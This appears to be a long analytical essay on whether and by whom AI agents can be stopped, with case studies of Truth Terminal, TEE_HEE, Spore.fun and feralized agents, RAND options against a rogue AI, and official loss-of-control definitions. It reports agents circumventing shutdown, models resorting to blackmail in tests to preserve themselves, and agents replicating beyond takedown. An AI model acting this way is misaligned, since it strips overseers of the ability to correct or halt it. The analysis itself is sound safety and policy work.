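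David Lewis proposed a repair in "Finkish Dispositions" (1997). Roughly, we identify the property inside the wire that normally produces the current, then ask what would happen if the wire kept that property for long enough after the touch. By this test, a wire that the device is about to switch off correctly counts as live.

This repair would be a mistake for AI agents. Suppose an agent can administer its own server and changes the password whenever its operator logs in. The operator's password is valid until the operator uses it. If the operator tried to stop the agent and the password stayed valid for another minute, the agent would halt, so by Lewis's method the operator has the ability to stop it. But people who ask whether an operator can stop an agent want to know whether an attempt would succeed, and this one would fail. The plain conditional, which Martin showed to be wrong for wires,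 correctly implies that the operator cannot stop this agent.

It also works well for abilities that someone gains in the course of trying. Suppose an operator has lost a key, but the hosting company replaces keys within two days for any customer who proves their identity. The operator has no working key now, but an attempt that began with a phone call would succeed within the week, so it seems right to say that the operator can stop the agent within a week. The investor whose share purchase completes in 25 days is in much the same position.

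### Agents that resist

An agent that can respond to an attempt to stop it needs no special device to defeat that attempt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists circumventing shutdown mechanisms to continue a task among the behaviors of concern. An estimate of *F* should therefore use the chance that a stop attempt succeeds against the agent's likely response. If a stop command has worked a hundred times on an idle agent, that is little evidence that it will work on an agent that is halfway through a task and can edit the files that control it.

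An agent can also resist by pressuring the person who would shut it down. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), versions of Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail in tests before release to preserve themselves. Suppose an agent threatens to publish its operator's private messages if the operator shuts it down. The switch still works, but under the definition, the damage from the messages counts toward the cost, and whether the operator can stop the agent depends on whether that damage exceeds *c*.

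That answer isn't available if the agent persuades its operator that shutting it down would be wrong. The definition depends only on what would happen if the operator tried to stop the agent, so even a completely persuaded operator would still have the capacity to stop it. This operator would not count as having control under Frankfurt's requirement that the driver be prepared to intervene, or under exercised control. Defining control as the capacity to stop an agent therefore leaves out whether the operator is willing to stop it.

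### Parties that don't know, and groups that can't agree

A party can have the means to stop an agent without knowing that the agent exists. To stop ChaosGPT, for example, OpenAI would first have to find out which customer's key to revoke, and that is the hardest part. The definition works better if the attempt starts from what the party knows at *t*, so that time spent searching counts toward *d*. Under the accounting standard IFRS 10, a holder's inability to get the information it needs can similarly disqualify a right.

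In the invented example, the hosting company succeeded 90 percent of the time *if someone told it* about the agent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that anyone notices the agent, works out where it is running and reports it in time. The chance that the company stops it is then 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. This is the public's protection from an agent that nobody has reported yet, while the 90 percent applies only once the company has a report. Both figures are useful, but someone who writes "the hosting company could stop it" should say which they mean.

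Under IFRS 10, investors who can direct a company only by acting together control it collectively, and none of them controls it alone. The more members of a group who must agree, the less likely the group's rights are to count, unless the members have some way to act together, such as an independent board. In an example from the European Commission's text, one investor holds 48 percent of a company's votes, and thousands of others, none with more than 1 percent, hold the rest. The small shareholders could outvote the large one if they all opposed it, but they have no arrangement for consulting each other, and the 48 percent investor has power over the company.

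The small shareholders would succeed if they all tried, and so would people who could stop an AI agent only by acting together. But organizing a joint attempt may be harder than carrying it out. If that difficulty were ignored, humanity would count as able to stop any agent that depends on electricity. A group should therefore count as *P* only if it has some way of deciding to act, and the time it takes to decide should count toward *d*.

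Even a group willing to stop an agent can fail to do so. Suppose an agent has copies at four hosting companies, and each company would succeed in shutting down its copies 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. All four would succeed only 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of the time. With twelve companies, the figure is about 28 percent.

Governments also take time to decide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organization. Participants played a committee of the US National Security Council facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and discuss the options before recommending a response. If *P* is the US government, meetings like these use up part of *d* before anyone tries to stop the agent.

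### Remedies too costly to use

Another RAND paper shows why the definition needs a limit on cost. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has spread, or will soon spread, to computers around the world and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer chose methods that might have global reach and the United States could conceivably use alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes the AI is outside human control. Yet if any of these methods worked, a definition with no limit on cost would imply that the US government had control of the AI all along, because it could stop it.

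The most destructive method is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse toward the ground, inducing high voltages in wires and possibly destroying electronics. At its peak, the field could reach 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long. But buildings weaken the field, and one with metal siding and no windows would reduce it tenfold. The strongest part of the pulse from one explosion would cover about 100,000 square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

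For this to make sense, there would have to be enough suitable weapons, and the pulses would have to disable the right equipment and damage the AI more than people's ability to fight it. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating against what looked like a first strike. Vermeer concludes that these conditions are extremely unlikely to hold all at once. Nobody could learn how well the method works without setting off a real pulse. The method therefore fails on cost for any reasonable value of *c*, and quite possibly on probability as well.

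Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it depends on many organizations. One way would be to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organizations run its root servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they all shut down their servers together, most name lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. A capable AI might not need the names, since it could use the numerical addresses directly.

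The largest network providers could instead withdraw the routes that direct internet traffic, but many of these companies are outside the United States. People could also unplug the physical connections, but there are more than 1,500 active exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible, though disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

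All these shutdowns would cause enormous economic harm, and Vermeer points out that they would only contain the AI. Copies already running would keep running, cut off from one another, and people would have to hunt them down without the internet. If "halt" means that every copy stops, even an internet shutdown that works perfectly doesn't halt the AI.

The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would spread and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these more likely to work than the alternatives, but they are speculative. To succeed, a hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target, and its makers might then be unable to stop it.

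Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and considered only an AI that has spread too widely for them to work. The findings therefore have little bearing on an agent on one rented server, which a hosting company can easily switch off. They also concern a government acting alone without preparation. Vermeer argues that if countries and companies had planned together before a crisis, they could respond locally and quickly, with much less damage. Such planning could let a group stop an AI that its members cannot stop today, even if the AI itself does not change.

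## Truth Terminal: checking control lever by lever

Stopping an agent can mean several things, even when it runs on a single computer. Someone might switch off the computer, lock the agent out of its social media account or take away its money, and different people may be able to do each. Most agents that act in public have at least five such levers.

| Lever | What its holder can do | What may carry on regardless |
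|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrain it, change its instructions or withdraw access to it | Copies of the model that other people run |
| Hosting | Shut down the machine or program that runs the agent | Copies of the agent on other machines |
| Account | Hold back posts, change the password or suspend the account | The agent, which keeps producing text that nobody sees |
| Money | Freeze or move the funds | The agent, until its next bill is due |
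| Legal owner | Order whoever holds the other levers to use them | Everything, if that person refuses |

For each lever, we can ask whether anyone uses it (exercised control) and whether anyone could use it (capacity to stop). The answers may differ between levers; for example, an operator might check every post but never look at the agent's wallet.

Truth Terminal, an AI agent with its own X account, became famous in 2024 for apparently making itself rich. A check of each control lever suggests that it was not left to run itself, although people often cite it as an agent released to do so.

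### From a training mistake to a fortune

Andy Ayrey made Truth Terminal. Helm, writing for The Information, describes him as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. In early 2024 Ayrey had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talk to each other and stored the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. Pirate Wires puts the total at 9,000. In one of them, the models made up a parody religion about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web.

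Ayrey then tried to train a model on his conversations with Claude, so that a copy of himself could continue the discussion. Because of a coding error, most of the training data consisted of exchanges in which Claude refused his requests. The resulting model was much cruder and more attention-seeking than he had intended. It also produced text about not wanting to be deleted and about getting onto other computers. According to Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the underlying model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. Ayrey estimated the training data at perhaps 500 megabytes.

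He gave the model an X account that summer. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates its first posts to June, while Pirate Wires puts the account's start in July. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, followed it early on and discussed a grant with it in public. On July 9 he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the account had tweeted.

In October, Truth Terminal's account posted about a new species of goatse called Goatseus Maximus. An anonymous developer created a cryptocurrency token, GOAT, named after it, and the account endorsed the token. The total value of GOAT tokens reached $225 million within days and eventually $1.3 billion, according to Pirate Wires. Traders donated tokens to the agent's wallet in the hope of a mention, and its GOAT holdings alone were soon worth more than $1 million.

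### Autonomous, or nearly so

Many descriptions from that time give Ayrey no part in the posting. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, the notes to an episode of their podcast, call it an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* describes an agent that manages its own account "without human involvement". Owen (2024), in Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, credits the bot with running the account and becoming the first AI agent millionaire. Ettinger was more doubtful in the Daily Dot's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...*, telling the story of an agent getting rich by itself and then adding "Or… not."

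The BBC reported in 2025 that Truth Terminal can't post without Ayrey. He chooses among candidate posts, and he called full autonomy "irresponsible".

Much of this was public a year earlier. Protos reported in October 2024 that Ayrey had admitted the agent was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. The same month, an anonymous user proposed a correction to a post on X, saying that the agent wrote its own content but its human creator curated and posted it (preserved in Birdwatch Archive, 2024). The correction is weak evidence by itself, because it cites only press coverage and a meme encyclopedia. But it agrees with the method Ayrey described to Agnew, which was to "select branches", pick out the salient parts, create completions and work his way toward something novel.

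A completion is the text a model produces to continue the text it is given. The same opening can lead to many different completions because the model selects each next word partly at random. A person can pick one completion and have the model continue from there. If Ayrey chose among three continuations at each of four points, his choices would select one of 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences. He could therefore have a large influence on the final post without writing any of it.

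But Ayrey can only choose from what the model offers, and his most dependable power is to publish nothing. If all three continuations concern goatse, he would have to change the prompt, retrain the model or write the post himself to get a post on another subject.

### Who holds each lever

Ayrey holds the model lever and has used it repeatedly. Protos says he modifies the agent's code. After traders bombarded the account with requests to promote their tokens, he built a filter that reduced its dealings with them. His research lab, Upward Spiral, has also been working on training to give Truth Terminal and other models what he calls "pro-social" values.

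Few outsiders could do anything comparable. OpenAI could have cut ChaosGPT off from its model, but Meta can't switch off a copy of Llama that someone has already downloaded. Protos also lists Claude among the models behind the account. Anthropic could presumably cut off the agent's access to Claude, though it's unclear how much of the agent would still work.

As for the hosting, Protos says Ayrey could terminate the agent at any moment. He seems to have switched it off routinely in the early days, since he told Agnew that one of its first outputs was a complaint about being turned off when he had finished playing with it. If he rents the computer, the hosting company can switch the agent off too. If Truth Terminal moved to its own hardware, an alarmed stranger would have no hosting company to contact. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading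 of FARTCOIN* reports Ayrey's statement that the agent's new foundation could afford graphics processors, the chips that run such models.

Supervision is best documented for the X account, where Ayrey decides which posts appear. X could also suspend the account, with the same limited effect as in ChaosGPT's case. A third party could also take over such an account. In late October 2024 a hacker took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote tokens. Had the hacker taken Truth Terminal's account instead, they could have published posts that the model hadn't written and Ayrey hadn't chosen.

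People have made the important decisions about the money, too. In January 2025 Ayrey and a financial committee discussed how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market. They accepted an anonymous offer for part of its holdings in Fartcoin, another token that Truth Terminal's posts had inspired, and completed the sale privately on January 21. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would move the price. According to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, Ayrey's condition was that the tokens be "held responsibly". Some of the proceeds went into more GOAT.

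Pirate Wires reports that the model has repeatedly offered Ayrey all its memecoin money. Such an offer moves no tokens unless someone with access to the wallet acts on it. The phrase "AI millionaire" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the agent could spend its fortune as a person would. An agent that could sign its own transactions might keep paying for hosting after its operator had stopped, but Truth Terminal's money doesn't appear to give it that independence.

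None of these levers controls GOAT itself. Neither Ayrey nor his agent created the token, and traders could keep trading it even if he deleted Truth Terminal. The agent's posts helped start a market that Ayrey can influence but can't shut down. Someone who calls Truth Terminal uncontrollable because of GOAT is describing the traders' behavior more than the agent's.

### The foundation

The arrangement has changed most in its legal ownership. In 2024 Protos argued that Andreessen had knowingly given his money to a person rather than a program, and that Ayrey, as the owner of the assets, had legal duties when promoting investments. In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that lets the AI enter contracts with the help of human custodians. He also said the foundation would work on a lasting council structure.

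Pirate Wires presents the foundation as a step toward legal personhood for the agent, but for now the contracts need human custodians. If Ayrey transferred the computer and the account to the foundation, and its rules prevented him from closing them down alone, some of his power over the agent would pass to the custodians or the council. Their ability to stop Truth Terminal would then depend on how, and how quickly, they make decisions.

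It is unclear how far any such transfer has gone. Ayrey was still choosing the posts when the BBC reported on the agent, after the foundation was set up. An undated directory entry, The Grid's *Truth Terminal*, lists the agent as live and "semi-autonomous". There is no good evidence that Ayrey has since let it post by itself.

### Why its posts are under control on both definitions

Ayrey chooses among candidate outputs, which means he watches what the agent produces, compares it with what he wants and acts on the difference before anyone else reads it. He also rejects some material outright. He mentioned "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" when explaining to Pirate Wires why he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma. This meets even the strict version of exercised control, which requires somebody to have actually made a correction.

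Ayrey can just as clearly stop the posts. Truth Terminal posts only when he does something to make it post, so he can stop it immediately by doing nothing, whereas ChaosGPT's operator had to act to stop that agent. If Ayrey fell ill or lost interest, the account would go quiet, while most abandoned agents keep running until something breaks or the money runs out.

Ayrey also doesn't have to decide how often to check the agent, because he approves each post before it is published, however fast the model writes. This means the agent can publish no faster than he can read.

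Truth Terminal isn't a deliberately released agent in its posting, because a person approves its posts. It is even further from being an agent that nobody can stop. A forecaster who relied on its posts and reputation to count it as an AI operating outside human control would be wrong under either definition.

This conclusion covers only the posts. Truth Terminal also talks with people in a forum at Upward Spiral, including specialists in AI consciousness and child development. Ayrey's choice of posts for X wouldn't by itself protect these people from a manipulative reply in the forum, and it isn't clear whether anyone checks the replies first. He could still end the conversations by shutting the agent down, so he has the capacity to control them, but he may not be exercising it.

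Supervision doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal once tweeted about a token because another account had threatened to throw Truth Terminal into a bathtub with a microwave. If Ayrey was approving every post by then, he approved that one, perhaps because it was funny. If he wasn't, his supervision was looser during the token craze than the BBC later found. Strangers could pressure the agent in both cases, but in the second it acted on that pressure without a person's approval.

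### A veto that its holder may seldom use

Ayrey has also talked as though the agent were in charge. He told Agnew that it was "certainly agentic" and had persuaded him, through its humor and stickiness, to act on its behalf. On October 21, 2024, he posted a summary of the project, reproduced by IQ.wiki, that includes the step "misaligned language model persuades human". Pirate Wires describes him as committed at least "to the bit" of treating the agent as a sovereign entity.

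It is hard to judge how seriously to take this. Ayrey said on a podcast that he had decided to play a gullible researcher whom the model manipulates into doing its bidding, so some of these remarks are part of a performance. Protos goes further and treats the whole story of the independent robot as a brilliant piece of character management. Ayrey also has reasons to overstate both the agent's independence, which attracts more attention and donations, and his supervision of it, which makes it sound safer.

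But suppose he is sincere and feels bound to publish whatever the agent "intends". He would then be like an interpreter at a diplomatic meeting, who chooses every word the other side hears and could refuse to speak, but considers it their job to translate faithfully. Most people would say that the diplomat, not the interpreter, decides what gets said.

Comparing Ayrey to an interpreter does not affect his capacity to stop the agent, since an interpreter can always fall silent. But it weakens the case that he exercises control, which depends on whether someone compares the agent's actions with what *they* want. If Ayrey picks the candidate he considers wisest or least harmful, he is steering toward his own goals. If he picks the one most typical of Truth Terminal, he is still choosing, but he is judging by the model's character. One could reply that fidelity to the character is his goal, as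 it would be for a novelist. That reply seems fair as long as he would set fidelity aside when a post looked dangerous, because he would then be prepared to intervene, like Harry Frankfurt's driver coasting downhill. If he would publish anything the agent seemed to mean, he could still stop the agent but would have no intention of doing so.

A log of the candidate posts would help settle which of these is closer to the truth, but the share Ayrey rejects could be misleading. If the model offers five posts and he publishes one, he has rejected 80 percent of them, yet he may not have overruled the agent, because all five might say much the same thing. The most informative cases would be those in which he disliked all five, since they would show whether he published nothing or published one anyway. His remark to Pirate Wires shows that he holds some things back, but not how often.

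## Agents whose makers can no longer stop them

Truth Terminal stops posting if Ayrey does nothing, and ChaosGPT's operator could end it with a keystroke. Some makers have tried to give up the power to stop their agents. A lost ability to stop an agent is *renounced capacity* if its holder destroyed it on purpose, and *lapsed capacity* if it disappeared without anyone choosing it, for example because the only person who knew the password died. A maker who has also stopped steering the agent has lost control whether that is defined as abdication or as inability. The literature describes several agents as impossible for their makers to stop, but the best-known ones turned out to have an off switch.

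### The pet rock experiment

In *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), the AI company Nous Research describes TEE_HEE, an agent it built with partners from the cryptocurrency industry. The agent had its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet and posted every 30 minutes.

Its makers wanted to prove that no human was secretly behind the posts. They complained that Truth Terminal's followers had to trust a person to copy its output into X faithfully. A promise not to interfere wouldn't solve this, because people can't choose to forget a password they have seen. Outsiders may therefore be able to verify that an operator is locked out, but not that one has abdicated.

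The makers deliberately kept themselves from knowing the agent's passwords while it ran. Its program ran in a sealed part of a processor, which even the machine's administrator can't read or alter, and only that program held the credentials for the X account, the email address and the wallet. Outsiders could check that the program matched the published code. While it ran, the makers couldn't post as the agent, delete its posts or change its behavior. After seven days, the program was to reveal the X account's credentials so that the makers could take the account back or hand it to another AI.

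*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a paper on cryptographic identity for agents, says this prevented any developer from acting as the agent during the run. But the developers could still stop it. Nous Research acknowledged that the agent ran on a single machine and that "we can simply pull the power plug". The agent also relied on an outside service, OpenRouter, to pass its requests to a language model, and OpenRouter could have refused them. X could also have stopped it from posting there by suspending its account.

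The makers gave up control of the agent's account and money but kept control of its hosting. For a week they couldn't correct anything it wrote, a restriction their own hardware enforced, so the agent was out of control in the exercised sense. They could still have stopped it at any time. Stopping it early might have meant losing the account, if the only copy of the password disappeared with the program, but that loss would be worth accepting to halt an agent that is doing harm.

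For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed developers, founders and experts who work on such agents, and found that interest in decentralization, privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership drove the work. Supporters also trust an agent more if no human can manipulate it for profit. But the protection against tampering also keeps anyone from repairing the agent. Language models make mistakes and attackers can deceive them, so an agent can make bad decisions even if it is guaranteed that nobody has tampered with it.

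### Spore.fun

A more ambitious project, Spore.fun, launched on December 25, 2024. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which offers computing on sealed processors, designed a population of agents that would support themselves and reproduce. Each agent launched its own cryptocurrency token and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly different settings. One that missed this target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

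*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes this as close to the maximum of what it calls sovereignty, and says that even the original developers couldn't terminate the agents after deployment. But the same authors' earlier study, *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), reports that the developers had a "kill switch" that could terminate any agent at will. The 2025 study is based on two one-hour interviews with core developers and four months of observation, while the 2026 passage is a short illustration that doesn't mention what happened to the switch. The developers may have removed it in the meantime, but for the first half of 2025 the earlier study is the better evidence, and it implies that the makers could still stop their agents.

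The developers also did some steering. Automated traders were buying up each new agent's tokens at launch, leaving few for anyone else and the agent short of funds. The developers changed the launch procedure to protect later generations, then changed it again. This is control over the lineage more than over any individual agent, much as a breeder can shape a line of dogs without training any of them.

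Other parties had power over the agents too. X limited how often they could post, required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools, and in April 2025 banned "inauthentic" accounts. Hu and Rong say that domain registrars and the places where the tokens traded could also cut a lineage short. The original agent's descendants didn't last long anyway. It had 13 over four generations, and by May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

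The Freysa experiment is a clearer case of makers giving up control, though only over one kind of decision. An agent controlled a prize fund, and people tried to talk it into paying out. According to Hu and Rong, no human could override its decisions about the money except by persuading it. Their claim is limited to those decisions, so someone may still have been able to switch the agent off.

### Agents that outlive their owners

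An agent can also lose its owner without anyone intending it. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider agents that operate through a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain, and that earn enough to pay their own bills. The owner might die or lose the key. If the owner is an online organization that makes decisions by vote, its members might lose interest and stop voting. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change, so the agent keeps working and its bills keep being paid from its wallet.

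Hu and Fangting call such agents *feralized*, after domesticated animals that establish themselves in the wild. Once people stop monitoring an agent, they also stop correcting it, so any changes in its behavior go unnoticed and accumulate. Its surroundings continue to shape it as companies replace old language models with new ones, its memory fills with whatever it encounters, and some of its habits make money while others lose it. Eventually the owner's original goal no longer describes what the agent does, and the behavior that remains is whatever earns enough to keep it running.

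Spore.fun provides some evidence for this kind of drift. Two of its agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code. After two weeks of different interactions on X, Adam's posts rejected human involvement in the design of its offspring, while Eve's welcomed it. Online trolls also discovered that if they repeated an insult often enough, an agent would store it in memory and start echoing it. These changes are limited because, as Hu and colleagues point out in their interview study, experience alters an agent's memory but not the underlying model. Larger changes would probably require a replacement model or the agent editing its own code.

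Adam and Eve's developers were alive and paying attention, however, so drift doesn't require an owner's death. MJ Rathbun's operator was in regular contact with the agent and still couldn't say when some of its instructions had changed. The first steps in Hu and Fangting's sequence follow from abdication alone. An owner who has stopped looking can come back, read the logs and fix the agent or shut it down, but an owner who has died or lost the only key can't.

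### What wildlife law suggests

Hu and Fangting compare feralized agents with feral animals because deciding who is responsible for an animal is an old legal problem. Owners are responsible for their domesticated animals. Wild animals belong to nobody until someone captures them, and nobody is liable for the harm they do. Feral animals fall between the two, and lawmakers have settled their status case by case. The United States, for example, protects wild horses as part of its heritage but treats feral pigs as pests.

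The paper draws four possible policies from this. Lawmakers could forbid abandonment by requiring every agent to have a named owner and an heir. They could adopt a rule of capture, under which whoever regains control of an ownerless agent keeps it. They could treat harmful agents as an invasive species, which would mostly mean quarantining them. Websites would stop listing them, and companies that issue digital dollars would freeze their funds. Or lawmakers could protect some agents, if enough people came to value them as a sort of digital wildlife.

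Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States because they are good hunters, and an ownerless trading agent could likewise do damage while working perfectly. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, as Hu and Fangting recognize. A government can kill feral pigs as a last resort, but in their view it has no such option for an agent on a blockchain that nobody can alter.

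Their paper is a work of speculative design, which uses invented objects from a possible future to provoke discussion, and it mixes fact with fiction. Spore.fun is real, and so is The DAO, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that people could halt in 2016 only through a disputed change to the rules of the whole network. The standard at the center of the paper, ERC-42424, is fictional and dated February 20, 2035. It would require every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. The registry of deaths that it relies on is also fictional, as is the grieving child who has a court order but no address to serve it on. Hu and Fangting developed the story by playing out attacks and defenses with language models. They document no actual feralized agent, and they remark that a single one would make the category real.

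### How close such agents are

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a *self-sovereign agent* as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources it needs and acts without ongoing human participation. Such an agent could support itself whether or not an owner was still around. It must work without live supervision, pay for its own operation, be able to move or copy itself to other computers, and adapt when conditions change.

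They describe four levels of progress toward this. ChaosGPT would belong at the first, where a human sponsor provides everything and can end the run by withdrawing that support. An agent at the second level covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host. At the third, it has copies elsewhere, so it survives the loss of any one machine. At the fourth, it also adapts to efforts to block it.

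Two of these thresholds can be written as inequalities. An agent supports itself if its expected revenue *R* at least equals its operating cost *C*, or E[*R*] ≥ *C*. It persists if its copies appear faster than people remove them, or λ(spawn) > λ(takedown). The second condition depends on how hard people are trying to remove the copies. If nobody is, λ(takedown) is zero, and an agent that copies itself once a year meets the condition. To measure whether people *could* stop the agent, rather than whether they *are* stopping it, λ(takedown) would have to be the rate they would achieve with a serious effort.

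Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but that one is possible in the near term. The main obstacle is earning enough money to keep running. One agent they mention published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. In a 2025 test of complete freelance projects, leading agents succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time. Small errors also build up over long tasks, and agents that modify themselves can lose abilities. Such results go out of date quickly, though. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task an agent can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

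Developers may also not want to give up the ability to stop their agents. A developer who hopes to profit from an agent might share a wallet with it, and could then cut off its funds by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangements that pay the developer will appear before fully independent ones. They also argue that developers gain from making agents hard for platforms to shut down, since a suspended account earns nothing. If they are right on both points, developers seeking profit have reason to build agents that they can stop but outsiders struggle to. Someone who releases an agent as an experiment, out of ideology or with malicious intent has less reason to keep the ability to stop it.

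Allen and colleagues use the term *unstoppable autonomous agents* for agents "that cannot be shut down", whether someone released them on purpose or they escaped. In the research they review, models could copy themselves on the machine they already ran on. Models had also completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers, but not the whole process, and identity checks were particularly difficult for them. They also reject the popular idea that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent independent, because a wallet lets an agent spend money without approval but doesn't prevent its operator from turning off the server.

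Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a commentary, makes a similar distinction about the agents in what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. It classes them as rogue but not sovereign, because they didn't copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain replacement computing power. Its author expects truly sovereign agents to exist sooner or later.

### Unstoppable by whom?

Saying that an agent "cannot be shut down" can mean that its maker cannot stop it, that no single party can, or that nobody can, even by acting together. Each claim is stronger than the one before.

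An agent that its maker can't stop may still be easy for a hosting company or model supplier to stop, so the maker's inability to stop it is only weak evidence of how dangerous it is to everyone else.

Most of the 2026 definitions concern the middle claim. Hu and Rong define sovereignty as the "practical absence of unilateral override power" over a system's continued existence, and treat it as a matter of degree. Qu and colleagues require only that shutdown by any single actor be "practically difficult". Neither definition rules out several parties stopping an agent together. For example, no single party could halt the DAO, but enough of the network's participants eventually agreed to. That took time and split opinion, so whether the group could stop it depends on how much delay and disagreement one allows.

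None of these papers documents an agent that nobody could stop. A language model has to run on physical machines, and each machine has an owner who can unplug it. Finding the right machine may be harder, because the owner of a sealed processor can't see what is running inside. Hu and Rong describe an agent's protection as a stack of layers, from undersea cables up to the agent's own program, and point out that the agent remains vulnerable to a failure in any layer.

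Running out of money can also stop an agent, though less permanently than a shutdown. Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but can't die, because anyone could revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. Bankruptcy still counts as halting under a definition that requires an agent to stay stopped until someone deliberately restarts it. But whoever froze the agent's funds couldn't stop a stranger from sending it more.

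### Which date counts

These losses of control can happen months apart. Suppose an operator releases an agent in January and never looks at it again. In March the operator loses the only key to it. The hosting company can still shut it down until June, when the agent spreads to several companies, none of which can stop all the copies alone. If control means steering, the agent has been out of control since January. If it means the operator's ability to stop the agent, the agent went out of control in March, and if it means any single party's ability to stop it, in June. Unless a definition specifies which loss it means, we can't use it to determine when the agent went out of control, or whether it had done so by the end of February.

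An owner might also lose the power to stop an agent before losing the power to steer it. Someone who has lost the key, for example, might still be able to send instructions that the agent follows. Losses can also be temporary. The pet rock's makers gave up the power to correct it at launch, but were due to get the account back a week later. Anyone defining loss of control has to decide whether a week is long enough to count.

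There may be no moment when the makers of some agents lost control of them. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), another work of speculative design, describes a will that starts an AI agent after the writer's death. The agent would carry out the writer's wishes indefinitely, and no custodian could override it, although the will could specify in advance how to end it. People have drafted such wills on the project's website and tested them in simulations, but the project hasn't activated any. Someone who wrote such a will would never have steered the running agent or been able to stop it.

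## What official definitions say, and whether giving up control counts as losing it

Several governments and research organizations have defined what it means to lose control of an AI. They mostly had in mind powerful systems that escape people trying to contain them, so their definitions are an awkward fit for an agent released on purpose. They also disagree about how serious an event has to be to count. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". It adds that a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically qualifies as a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deliberately limits its definition to catastrophic risks.

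### What each definition requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines loss of control as the danger of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

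The Code defines loss of control in terms of the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, so a company that has an off switch but never uses it hasn't lost control. The Code lists the "level of human oversight" and the way a company releases its model among possible sources of risk. Leaving a model unwatched may therefore lead to a loss of control, but isn't one in itself. A loss of control also doesn't have to be irreversible, because the Code treats difficulty of reversal as a contributing feature of systemic risks, not an essential one.

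The word "or" in the definition is ambiguous. Someone who has lost the ability to walk or talk can do neither, and on that reading humans lose control only when they can't direct the model, can't modify it and can't shut it down. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who reviewed such definitions for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, take the looser view that being unable to direct a model reliably is enough. Nous Research's pet rock experiment shows the difference, though it is too small for the Code to apply. For a week, its makers could unplug the agent but couldn't change its behavior, so they had lost control on the looser reading but not on the stricter one.

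The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has defined loss of control in two ways. In the 2025 edition, one or more AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), regaining control has to be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether control counts as lost when regaining it is very difficult but possible. Under the new wording, it does. The definition of capacity to stop has a similar cost limit. If the only way to halt an AI is to shut down the internet, people have lost control of it even if the shutdown would work.

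The 2025 edition also defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Both editions' definitions of loss of control are hard to meet because they use the word "anyone". An operator who loses the only key to an agent hasn't caused a loss of control in this sense if the hosting company can still easily shut the agent down.

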